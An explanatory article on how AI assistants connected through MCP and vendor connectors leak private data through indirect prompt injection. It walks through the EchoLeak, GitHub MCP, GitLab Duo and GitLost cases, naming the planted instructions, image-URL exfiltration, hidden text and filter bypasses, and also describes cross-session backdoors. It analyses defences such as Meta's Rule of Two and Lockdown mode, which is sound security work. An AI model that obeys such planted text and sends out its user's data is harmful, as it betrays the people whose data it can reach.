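# Data leaks through AI assistant connectors and Model Context Protocol integrations

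## How assistants are connected to other services

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot are products built on language models. Users can connect them to a mailbox, a file store, a code host, a database or a set of customer records, where the assistant can then look up information and act on the user's behalf. Some of these links are connectors, which are integrations that the assistant's vendor runs or lists. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling external tools that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024.

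A connected assistant can access its user's private data. It also reads text from people the user has never met, such as an email from outside the company, a comment on a public software project, or a customer's support ticket. Security researchers have repeatedly shown, on widely used products, that such text can cause the assistant to send private data to whoever wrote it. The attack uses the connection's normal functions, often with every component working as its developers intended.

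### One request, from question to answer

A language model only produces text. For anything else it depends on the application around it, which in MCP's vocabulary is the host. Each connected service sits behind a server, a program that offers a set of tools, and the host keeps a separate client, a small connecting component, for each server. Suppose a user has connected a mailbox and asks when a supplier will deliver. With the message names from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the official specification, the exchange goes like this:

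1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tools, each with a name, a description in plain language and a schema of the arguments it takes. The host places these definitions in the model's context, which is all the text the model has before it when it produces its next output.
2. The host adds the user's question. The model now produces either an answer or a tool call, here a request to run the mail-search tool with the supplier's name as its argument.
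3. The client passes the call to the server as a `tools/call` request. The host may ask the user for permission first.
4. The server runs the function. It uses the user's credential with the mail provider, which returns whatever that credential can open.
5. The server sends the result back, usually as text, and the host appends it to the context.
6. The model runs again on the longer context. It may write the answer, or it may produce another call, and then the round repeats from step 3.

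*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a security survey of MCP servers, divides the same round into seven steps and notes that once the first question has triggered a tool, later calls may run without any user oversight. The mail provider in step 4 cannot tell whether the user's question or a sentence in someone's email led to the request, because it receives only a valid request from a valid account, with no record of what prompted it.

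MCP keeps servers separate. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server receives only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. But the host gathers the results from all the servers into one conversation, so text from a mail server is in the model's context alongside a file server's tool definitions when the model picks its next call. According to the Model Context Protocol's overview, the standard does not cover how an application manages that shared context.

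### Who runs the code and who holds the token

The cycle is the same for every connection, but the programs and the credentials can sit in quite different places.

A local server is a program that runs on the user's own computer. When MCP came out, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) described local servers as processes that the Claude Desktop application starts and communicates with over standard input and output. Such a process can typically do whatever the user's account on that computer can do. Its credential for an outside service is often an API key (a long password for programs) stored in a configuration file on the same disk.

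A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the host connects to it over the internet. The company that provides the service often runs the server, as Figma and Zoom do. The user signs in to the service and approves the connection, and the service issues an access token, a string that the host stores and sends with each request in place of a password. (Access tokens are unrelated to a language model's tokens, which are the word fragments in which it processes text.) What an access token permits depends on its scopes and on the authorization rules in the MCP specification.

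Users don't have to install anything to use a vendor's connector. The vendor's cloud acts as the host and stores the access token, while the server may belong to the vendor or to the other service. In Claude, connectors and remote MCP servers are now mostly the same thing. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that its connectors directory lists over 950 MCP servers. An administrator can authorize a connector once for a whole organization. Employees then have it from their first login, so they may be using connections they never set up. A research preview also lets Claude connect to servers inside a company's private network.

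A vendor can fix a flaw in a hosted connector for all its users at once, but a faulty local server stays faulty until each user updates it. Willison (2025) notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that vendors have closed most of the leaks researchers reported to them, usually by blocking the route by which the data left. He adds that no vendor can do this for people who combine tools themselves.

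### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user or operator places instructions in content that a model reads while doing a task. The attacker writes an email, a document or a web page, and the victim's assistant retrieves it. The text joins the context in step 5, and the model's next tool call follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's question. According to Willison, models are vulnerable because they follow instructions in ordinary language, which is also what makes them useful. They cannot reliably rank instructions by origin, because the application combines everything into one sequence of tokens.

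Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database never interprets the values as commands. A language model receives instructions and data together, in one sequence of tokens. Applications label the operator's rules, the user's turn and tool results within that sequence, and developers train models to give less authority to tool results. But the labels are tokens too, and training only makes this behavior more likely and does not enforce it as software would enforce a rule.

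Even a perfect label on a sentence cannot show whether it is data or an instruction, because that depends on what the user meant by the task. For example, someone who tells an assistant to work through the requests in a shared to-do list wants it to act on text from a tool result.

In a March post on tool annotations, MCP's maintainers acknowledged that models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Models' behaviour also varies from run to run, so an attack that failed in a test may still work later.

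Zhao and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user asks for the latest social media posts about a conference, and the search tool returns one that contains instructions to any assistant that reads it. The model then calls a file tool to read the local configuration file that holds the API keys, and an email tool to send the contents out. The user sees only the posts he asked for. The attacker has not tampered with the host, the model or any server. The scenario requires all three tools in one session and a host that runs tool calls without asking the user.

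### Approval prompts and "always allow"

Between steps 2 and 3, the host can pause and ask the user to allow or refuse the call, typically with a prompt that shows the tool's name and arguments. The specification recommends such prompts but does not require them. It says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call, and that, to avoid malicious or accidental exfiltration, clients should display the inputs before sending a call. In internet standards, "SHOULD" allows an implementer to do otherwise for a good reason, unlike "MUST". The first revision, Model Context Protocol (2024), had the same wording about the human in the loop and, like the current one, left the interface design to the application.

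Answering one question can take many tool calls, and approving each one in a dialog soon becomes tiresome. Many hosts therefore offer an "always allow" button alongside one-time approval. Some also have a mode that runs every call without asking, such as the "auto-execution mode" in Zhao and colleagues' scenario. "Always allow" generally applies to the tool regardless of its arguments, which can lead to leaks. A user who grants it to a web-fetching tool while reading the news has also approved, in advance, a fetch of an address that an injected instruction tells the model to build from private data.

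Hosts can also skip the prompt on their own. Since March 2025, servers have been able to annotate their tools, for example with a hint that a tool is read-only or that it may be destructive. A host might then run read-only tools from a trusted server automatically and show the prompt only for deletions. According to the Model Context Protocol post, however, most clients trust any server that has been installed and make no further distinctions, and none shows the annotations in its approval prompts. A server can also supply deliberately false annotations, so the specification tells clients to distrust them unless the server is trusted.

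The read-only exemption makes sense for preventing accidents such as a deleted folder, but it is poorly suited to preventing leaks because the attacker's text gets in through reading. A separate hint covers tools that reach outside entities, and the maintainers advise treating what these tools return as possibly untrusted. They also report that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing, while companies want more annotations than exist.

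### From November 2024 to July 2026

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers had created it at the company because every new data source needed its own custom integration. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic announced support for local servers in Claude Desktop and promised tools for remote servers later. Ready-made servers available at launch could connect the assistant to private files in Google Drive, workplace chat in Slack, code on GitHub and Postgres databases, among others.

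Competitors adopted the standard within months, OpenAI in March 2025 and Google in April, according to the press reports listed in Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol*. In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic then counted over 75 connectors in Claude's directory. By July 2026 there were 950, roughly a twelvefold increase in under eight months.

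The protocol's fifth revision is dated 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol (2024) described the original as a "stateful session protocol". Client and server opened a session with a handshake, and the server could keep information about the client between messages. The new version drops the handshake and the session. Each request carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it, which makes large deployments much easier to run. The announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), also lists tighter authorization rules and at least twelve months' notice before old features are removed. It reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main development kits.

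A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, now returns a handle, an identifying string that the model passes back as an argument. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, objects that the string is visible in the conversation, where an attacker can use injected text to read it or plant one. This is right for servers without a login, where a handle works as a credential, according to the specification. For servers with a login, the guidance is to check on every call that the caller is authorized to use the handle. This would stop a stranger who contacts the server directly, but not an injected instruction that makes the user's own assistant use the handle.

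Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list, includes no change that labels the text of a tool result by how trustworthy its source is. GitHub and OpenAI co-wrote a draft proposal for trust and sensitivity labels, which was open in March 2026. The protocol's next revision is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026).

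### EchoLeak

The best-known leak of this kind from email and documents is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailbox, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats, and outsiders cannot use it. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how his team at the security firm Aim Labs got data out with a single email. The email covered many topics that staff might ask about, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it when the employee later asked an ordinary question. Its instructions were worded as if for the human recipient, so they passed Microsoft's injection filter. They directed the model to write the most sensitive item in its context into the address of an image. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed one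 way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that forwarded the request to the attacker's server, without the employee clicking anything. Ravia calls the central fault an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model draw on trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call it the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system, though "zero-click" is accurate only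 if asking Copilot a question does not count as an act by the victim. Willison (2025) found it less novel, describing it as an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen other products.

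## The three conditions for a leak

Every leak of this kind requires three conditions within one run of the assistant: untrusted content enters the context, private data is reachable, and an exit exists. EchoLeak met all three. Untrusted content is text that someone outside the user's circle of trust could have written or altered. An exit is any action that makes data readable to the attacker. A run lasts from the user's request until the host clears the context.

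This definition excludes leaks without an attacker. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an agent that works for a whole research group and keeps shared notes on its members' preferences. The notes on one member's crystallography experiments hint at unpublished plans, and the agent reveals these plans when a colleague asks what the group is doing. Nobody planted an instruction, so checking what the agent reads for injected text would not have prevented the leak.

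### A set of capabilities or a sequence of calls

In June 2025, Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of three capabilities in an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. An agent with all three is vulnerable whatever its user asks. People can check their setup against the list without knowing how the model works.

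Three weeks earlier, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) had introduced the term "toxic agent flow" to explain how a public GitHub issue could expose private repositories. In a toxic agent flow, injected text sets off a harmful sequence of tool calls, even though every tool is legitimate. (In tool poisoning, by contrast, the attacker hides instructions in a tool's own description.)

That July, Invariant Labs (2025), by then the research division of the security company Snyk, built the idea into a scanner. The scanner draws a graph of the tool sequences an agent could run. It marks how trustworthy each tool's output is, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out, then scores the paths that would end in harm. The lethal trifecta is one such path. Since the model chooses its tools while it runs, the analysis has to cover every combination of them. Ten tools allow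 1,023 combinations, even ignoring order.

Invariant's proposed fix for the GitHub leak, a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, shows how the two ideas differ. The agent keeps its tools, and its access token still opens every repository, so its list of capabilities looks the same. But the rule blocks the step from the public repository to a private one.

A list of capabilities can raise a false alarm when all three are present but no permitted path joins them. A flow graph can miss a path that its builder did not think of. While the agent is running, a monitor can recognize a leak only from the sequence of operations. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, each operation in such a leak looks legitimate and only the pattern of data flow reveals it. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), a test suite for agents connected to business software, the attacker's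 text comes in through a read on one service and the harm happens through a write on another.

### The argument, premise by premise

The trifecta leaves one thing implicit, which is that the model obeys the planted text. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Text written by an attacker can enter the context.
2. The model may follow instructions in that text.
3. In the same run, the context already contains private data, or the model can call a tool that fetches some.
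4. The model can then cause an action that makes this data readable to the attacker.
5. Nothing outside the model stops the calls along the way.

The attacker can therefore obtain private data, although the model may well ignore the attacker's text in a given case. In the threat model of Zhao and colleagues, the attacker needs only a place to put the text and an address that can receive data. The attacker does not need to know which files the victim has or which tools are connected.

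Each kind of defense removes one of these conditions. Filters on senders and sources keep the attacker's text out of the context. They work well for an agent that handles only internal material, but an agent on a support desk has to read what strangers write.

There is only weak evidence that training and injection detectors stop the model from obeying injected instructions. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, describes a study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, refining their attacks over many attempts. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the success rates originally reported for most of the twelve were near zero. Willison regards a filter that catches 95% of attacks as a failure, because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 5%. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved,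 OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June.

Narrower permissions reduce the private data an agent can reach, but matching them to the user's permissions doesn't prevent every leak. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) covers guidance by authors from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, and the SANS Institute, a security training organization. They recommend limiting each query to what the user is cleared to see. This stops an employee from talking the agent into showing him someone else's records, but it doesn't stop an injected instruction from sending out the victim's own records, which the victim is cleared to see. Preventing that requires giving the agent narrower permissions than the user has. *If Agents Were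 Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes a proxy between the agent and the data. The proxy applies the data owner's policy as the upper limit, and a separate policy for the agent can tighten that limit but never loosen it.

Allowlists for web addresses and mail recipients remove the route by which data leaves. Approval prompts and policy monitors add a check outside the model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that intercepts each action and compares it with a written policy. The monitor doesn't rely on assumptions about the model's reasoning, so it should still work after an injection has succeeded. But it doesn't guarantee protection against unsafe actions that the policy permits.

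### Three harmless tools

Suppose an assistant has tools to fetch web pages, read files on the user's disk and send mail, similar to those in Zhao and colleagues' scenario. The user asks it to summarize an article, and instructions planted in a comment below the article lead the model to mail a file of salary figures to the attacker.

The leak is still possible without the mail sender. The model can write the salary figures into a web address on the attacker's server and use the web fetcher to open it. The server logs the address, and the attacker reads the figures in the log. To prevent this, the host would also have to restrict the fetcher, for example to addresses that the user typed.

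If the assistant has the fetcher and the mail sender but no file reader, the files are safe. The model can still send anything private that the user pasted in earlier, because that text remains in the context. This leak is smaller, but it is ruled out only if the conversation contains nothing private.

Without the web fetcher, the assistant can still read files and send mail, so whether data can leak depends on who wrote the files. If the user wrote all of them, an attacker has no way to get instructions to the model. But a downloads folder often contains other people's PDFs, and one of these could contain instructions to read the rest of the disk and email its contents to the attacker.

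Removing any one tool may not be enough to prevent a leak, because a single tool can meet more than one of the conditions. Removing both the fetcher and the mail sender would leave no tool that can send data out, though data might still get out another way.

### Hard cases

The web fetcher both brings in untrusted content and provides a way to send data out. A single server can meet all three conditions. Willison writes in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that he had worried about people combining several servers, and then found all three in GitHub's server alone.

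TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes an unusual case in which the entry and exit were both inside the vendor's own systems. ChatGPT runs code in containers, sealed-off environments that have no direct internet access, and containers from different accounts cannot communicate directly. Check Point Research found that they could all reach one internal service that delivered software packages. Any container could attach text to an item there, and any other container could read it. The attacker left instructions in that store, and the victim then had to use a prompt or shared conversation from the attacker that directed ChatGPT to them. In the demonstration, ChatGPT fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account and left it in the same store for the attacker's session to collect, while answering the victim's question normally. OpenAI has since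 closed this path. "External communication" must therefore include any place the attacker can read, even one inside the vendor's network.

A read-only assistant that displays images has no tool for sending data, but it can still send data out through image requests, as happened in EchoLeak. A flow graph of tools alone would omit this route, because the host sends the request when it displays the image. Willison's wording covers it, since he counts image loads and even links that the user has to click.

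Attacks that use stored memory are harder to fit into the three conditions, because they don't happen in one run. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that takes three sessions, each starting with a fresh conversation. In the first, the agent writes the state of the attack to its memory. In the second, which has file access, it collects the target data and stores that too. In the third, which has network access, it sends the data out. The attacker must have trained the backdoor into the model beforehand, which is far harder than sending an email.

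*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tested attacks on seven agent configurations, including ones with GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Haiku 4.5. In these attacks, several skills (add-on packages for an agent) worked together through files that one session left for another. The attacks reached their goal in 64.7% of runs, and 44.1% of runs followed the complete chain across sessions. Resetting the conversation did not necessarily help, because the malicious influence was already in the files. The attack depends on skills, so these rates don't apply to text that arrives by email.

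The definition can cover such cases if stored text is classified by its origin. Notes that the agent wrote under the influence of a stranger's text then count as untrusted content when a later session loads them, and stored private data still counts as private. The last session of the three-session attack therefore meets all three conditions by itself. Existing safeguards generally can't connect the sessions because, according to *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), they judge each message in isolation, with no record of earlier sessions. The paper adds that an attack can build up outside the agent's memory, in the state of a tool or its environment.

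A colleague's document raises a different problem, because the user often wants the assistant to act on it. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) examined project documentation with installation steps, which coding agents are designed to follow, and found that models from four families also followed instructions planted there. The paper attributes this to how developers build instruction-following agents, not to a bug. An agent that ignored all instructions in the documentation could not install the software.

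A user can trust a document to decide some things but not others. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) treats a user's request to follow a recipe as authorization for the actions that come from the recipe, within the scope of that request. The paper's system also marks sensitive data when the agent reads it and blocks any call that would send marked data to an unauthorized destination. Under these rules, a colleague's project plan could have the agent add meetings to the calendar but could not determine who receives the salary file. If the colleague isn't allowed to see that file, copying it to a shared folder he can open would also be a leak.

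Some tasks require an agent to pass untrusted data to a tool. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. The agent has to take the account details from an untrusted page and enter them into a payment tool, so a rule that kept untrusted data out of that tool would make the task impossible.

### The Agents Rule of Two

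On 31 October 2025 Meta published a design rule based on a similar analysis. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of the following properties in one session, until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

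If a task needs all three conditions in one session, the agent should not act autonomously. Its actions need a person's approval or another reliable check.

Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical email assistant. Its developers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment without real private data. They could also let it read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Willison welcomed the rule because "change state" covers harms that the trifecta omits, such as damage from a write action. Because the twelve published defenses had performed so badly, he considered the rule the best practical advice available.

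Meta also lets an agent switch configurations partway through a session. An agent could browse the web first and gain access to internal systems only after permanently losing the ability to communicate. The stranger's text would still be in the context, but stolen data could not leave. As in a toxic flow, the order of the steps matters, and counting capabilities over the whole session would rule this design out. However, if the agent can still write to the internal systems, injected text can still do damage there.

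Willison soon found a flaw in Meta's diagram, which labeled an agent "safe" if it could read untrusted input and change state but had no sensitive access. He objected that this combination can still cause harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access includes access to any system that matters, so an agent without it would be working in something like a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The rule holds under Ayzenberg's definition of "sensitive", but developers have to decide in advance which systems matter, and the rule gives them no test for this.

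Meta's rule also has a gap in how it handles memory. Meta treats a session with fresh context as a new start, and its post does not discuss text that an agent carries over from earlier sessions. An attack spread over three sessions could comply with the rule in each one, unless developers count stored notes as untrustworthy input. The AWS and SANS guidance applies the same limit to components, advising against giving any one of them all three capabilities. This separation has a similar weakness if one component passes untrustworthy text to the next.

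The more practical objection is that many people want an assistant with all three properties. Under the rule, an assistant that answers strangers' mail from a private mailbox would have to ask the user before each reply. Meta concedes that some uses people want will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. It also warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

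## A public GitHub issue that exposed private repositories

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone with an account can open an issue in a public repository to report a bug or suggest an improvement. A pull request proposes a change to a repository's files, and everyone can read it if the repository is public. GitHub's official MCP server gives an assistant tools for working with repositories, issues and pull requests. On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs published a demonstration in which a single issue caused an assistant to reveal the contents of its user's private repositories.

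### The demonstration

The researchers used an account with one public repository, a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones that held personal projects and information about the account's owner. The attack took four steps:

1. The attacker opened an issue in the public repository. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* summarizes it as an admirer's request: the project was so good that its readme file should say more about the author and list the author's other repositories.
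2. The owner asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The assistant fetched them through GitHub's server, and the attacker's text entered the context. This was the untrusted content.
3. The assistant followed the text and read the private repositories, using the owner's own token. This was the private data.
4. The assistant put what it had found into a new pull request in the public repository. This was the exit.

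The pull request included the names of private repositories, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary. The owner could still have rejected the proposed change to the readme file, but anyone could already read the pull request.

In the issue, the attacker asked for all the private repositories, and so did not need to know their names. The data never left GitHub, where the attacker collected it, so an allowlist of web domains would have made no difference.

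The demonstration used one model in one application. Invariant Labs wrote that the problem affects any agent that uses the server, whatever the model. An attacker could try the same attack on any model, because the tools and the token are the same, but one successful run can't show how often other models would follow the instructions in the issue. The company also reported that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss this attack, but it didn't name them or give figures.

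### A broad token and waived approvals

The attack required two things on the user's side. The first was a token that covered both the public and the private repositories. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that the server does not ask for confirmation for each file it reads in a repository that the token covers. If the token had covered only the Pac-Man repository, the attack would have failed at step 3.

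The second was that nobody stopped the tool calls. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each one by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* describes an attack in which the user never sees a confirmation prompt, which is true only if the user has loosened the default in this way. On the default settings, the owner could have refused at several points, and the last prompt would have been for a pull request with the salary in its text.

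The owner might not have read that far. Someone who has asked an agent to deal with open issues expects it to create pull requests, so the tool's name would not have looked suspicious.

### Whether GitHub could have repaired it

Invariant Labs called this an architectural problem. The server's code had no flaw, so the company argued that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by patching the server, and that the system around the agent had to change. Invariant Labs was promoting two products for that system, a policy layer and a scanner, though this doesn't make its argument wrong.

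The demonstration exploited no bug in the server and assumed some recklessness by the user, according to heise online, which conceded that such recklessness is probably not far-fetched. The token did give the assistant access to private repositories that the task didn't require. But to avoid this, a developer who maintains both public and private projects would have to switch tokens between tasks, and a request to look at public bug reports doesn't suggest that private files are at risk.

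GitHub could have done something on its own in this case, contrary to the claim that it could do nothing. The private read and the public write both went through GitHub's server, and GitHub has a record of which repositories are private, so a server that logged the read could have refused the write. But it could not have determined whether the user wanted to publish private text, as a company does when it releases its code. It also could not have detected the leak if the agent had emailed the data through a different server. Only the host handles every call, which supports the architectural claim for any user with more than one server.

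### GitLab Duo, a leak the vendor could close

Four days earlier, Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* had described a similar leak at GitLab, a rival code host. GitLab Duo, the site's built-in assistant, ran on Anthropic's Claude. It answered questions by analyzing everything on the page the user was viewing. Duo followed instructions that the researchers planted in descriptions, comments, commit messages and source code. They could also make the text invisible to people, for example by setting it in white.

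Duo had the same permissions as the user who asked the question, so it could read a merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request) in a private project. The attacker had to specify which merge request, whereas the GitHub attacker could use the issue to ask for everything.

The attack used an image to send out private data. The page converted Duo's answers to HTML line by line, before the whole answer had arrived, so an image tag in an answer could become active. GitLab ran the answers through a standard sanitizing library, but that library leaves image tags in place by default. As in EchoLeak, the injected instructions made the assistant write private data into the address of an image, which the victim's browser then requested from the attacker's server. Legit Security demonstrated this with source code and explained that the same technique could reach confidential issues, such as reports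 of vulnerabilities that GitLab's users had not yet fixed.

Legit Security reported the flaw on 12 February 2025. GitLab changed Duo so that it no longer displays image or form tags that point outside gitlab.com, which stopped the published attack. According to Legit Security, GitLab confirmed that it had fixed both the HTML flaw and the prompt injection. But the patch the firm describes only blocks the route by which data left, and Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* judged that the risk remained.

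GitLab could make this fix with little disruption because hardly anyone needs an assistant's answer to load images from an untrusted server. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) reports that GitHub similarly turned off image display in Copilot Chat after data leaked through images there. In the MCP case, the data left through a pull request, which is harder to block because users often want the agent to create one.

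### What GitHub changed on its server

In August 2025 GitHub's hosted MCP server began scanning the inputs of all tool calls involving public repositories. If a call contains a secret, meaning a credential such as a password, key or token, the server blocks it by default but gives the user a link to proceed anyway. This helps prevent a dangerous kind of leak, because a stolen credential can open further systems. But GitHub states that the feature won't stop leaks of data other than credentials, model behavior outside tool calls, or leaks through channels it doesn't scan. It wouldn't have blocked the salary, the moving plans or the repository names. Later additions, such as the scanning tools that GitHub (2026) made generally available in May for repositories with its Secret Protection product, also look for credentials.

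In December 2025, GitHub introduced two measures aimed at the attacker's text (GitHub, 2025). One, which is on by default, removes hidden content, such as invisible characters and text that a browser would not display, from issues and pull requests before the model receives them. GitHub's example of hidden text is a request for a list of the user's private repositories. This filter would work against the invisible instructions used on GitLab, but not against the issue in the MCP demonstration, because its text was visible.

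The other measure, Lockdown mode, would have stopped the demonstrated attack. When a user switches it on, the server withholds issues, pull requests and comments in public repositories unless their authors have push access, which is the right to change the repository's files directly. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* had already reported on a proposal for such a filter soon after the attack became public, and called it interesting but crude because it would also remove many useful contributions. GitHub acknowledges this drawback in its documentation, which lists issue triage, planning and spam detection among the jobs for which a project may switch the mode off. A maintainer who asks an agent to go through bug reports, as in the demonstration, usually wants to include those from people without push access.

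An independent test in August 2026 found that Lockdown mode also blocks issues when the user's token isn't allowed to look up their authors' permissions. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes requests for two issues in a repository where the tester was not a collaborator, one written by an outsider and the other, apparently, by someone with push access. The server refused both. The mode therefore blocked access when it couldn't check permissions, but the test doesn't show that it can distinguish insiders from outsiders. The tester concluded that it suits people protecting their own repositories and is of little use for reading other people's.

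The permission check also had a bug. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644*, a server with several users could run the check with the first user's credentials instead of the requester's. The server could then wrongly trust outsiders' content, and if the first user's token expired, the protection failed altogether. Version 1.1.2 of the server fixes this.

GitHub has since prepared for a more general remedy by defining a label in the server's code for each tool's result. The label, documented on pkg.go.dev, a public index of software packages, records whether outsiders could have written the content and whether everyone may read it. Issue text is always labeled untrusted, even in a private repository. Results from a search across several repositories are labeled private if any of those repositories is private, because once the results are in the model's context together, the model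 can copy any of them anywhere.

With these labels, a host could have stopped the 2025 attack at its last step by detecting private data in the context and refusing to write to a public repository, however the model interpreted the issue. But according to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, a separate service enforces the labels. Microsoft describes the same division of work, in which an orchestrator carries the labels from one call to the next and a policy engine decides which calls may run. GitHub's design therefore agrees with the architectural claim, since the server can report where data came from but something outside it has to act on the report.

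### GitLost, a similar attack in 2026

The closest thing to a retest with a 2026 model is GitLost, an attack that the security firm Noma Security disclosed on 6 July 2026. It targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows, a preview product in which an AI agent carries out instructions that a project has written in plain language. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue to a person, then read the issue and replied with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the organization, including private ones.

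The researchers' issue looked like a list of routine questions from a sales executive, including one about a file in a private repository. The agent answered them all in a public comment, which included the private file's contents. The file was a short readme in a test repository, so nothing sensitive leaked, but the agent could have posted anything it was able to read.

mcp.directory's *GitLost* examined the published configuration and found Claude Opus 4.6 connected to GitHub's own MCP server in read-only mode. The agent could not have changed a single file. Its comment went out through a second server, which limited the agent to posting one comment but did not check what the comment contained. Nor was there an approval prompt for anyone to waive, because the workflow ran unattended.

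GitHub had also installed a step that scans proposed output for suspicious content. According to Noma, adding one linking word got the request past the safeguards because the word made the request look like part of the task. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that the researchers tried several variations before finding this wording. Since models' answers vary between runs, the word may have mattered less than the headlines suggested, but an attacker can also try several variations.

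Noma said that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait, but someone also had to assign the issue, and in the test the researchers did this themselves. A stranger might also have had more difficulty than the researchers because GitHub's default filter for public repositories lets these workflows read issues only from owners, members and collaborators. The researchers used their own repository, where an issue from the owner would pass the filter. Some projects do relax this default, and one of the sample workflows in GitHub's *Example* lowers it so that the agent can see issues from first-time contributors.

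The argument over responsibility was the same as the year before. Developers objected that the researchers had created a token covering private repositories and given it to the agent, against GitHub's written advice. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also called the workflow misconfigured. mcp.directory replied that a demonstration has to set up the condition it demonstrates, and that what matters is how many organizations use such a token, a number nobody in the dispute had. As of July, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported no fix in the code, and GitHub had not added Noma's proposed warning about sharing keys between repositories to its documentation.

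Other vendors' agents running on GitHub are open to the same attack. *GitInject* (2026) tested a workflow built on the coding agent Cline, which started whenever anyone mentioned the agent in a comment on an issue. An issue presented as a routine diagnostic request led Cline to list the owner's private repositories in its public reply. The paper proposes letting only members and owners start the workflow.

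## Poisoned files, emails and invitations that reach hosted connectors

A stranger can attack an agent on GitHub only if a project's owner lets the agent read issues written by outsiders. Mailboxes and calendars are easier targets because they are meant to receive messages and invitations from other people, and the attacker often needs only the victim's email address. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can read both mailboxes and calendars through connections that OpenAI and Google run.

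### How a stranger's text gets in

Users sometimes upload a poisoned file that somebody sent them. Somebody can also share a poisoned document with them on Google Drive, where it may turn up in searches next to their own files. Emails arrive without the recipient's consent, and Google Calendar can show an invitation before the recipient has accepted it. A company administrator may connect mail, calendars and documents to one search system, so poisoned text in any of them can come up in an employee's search.

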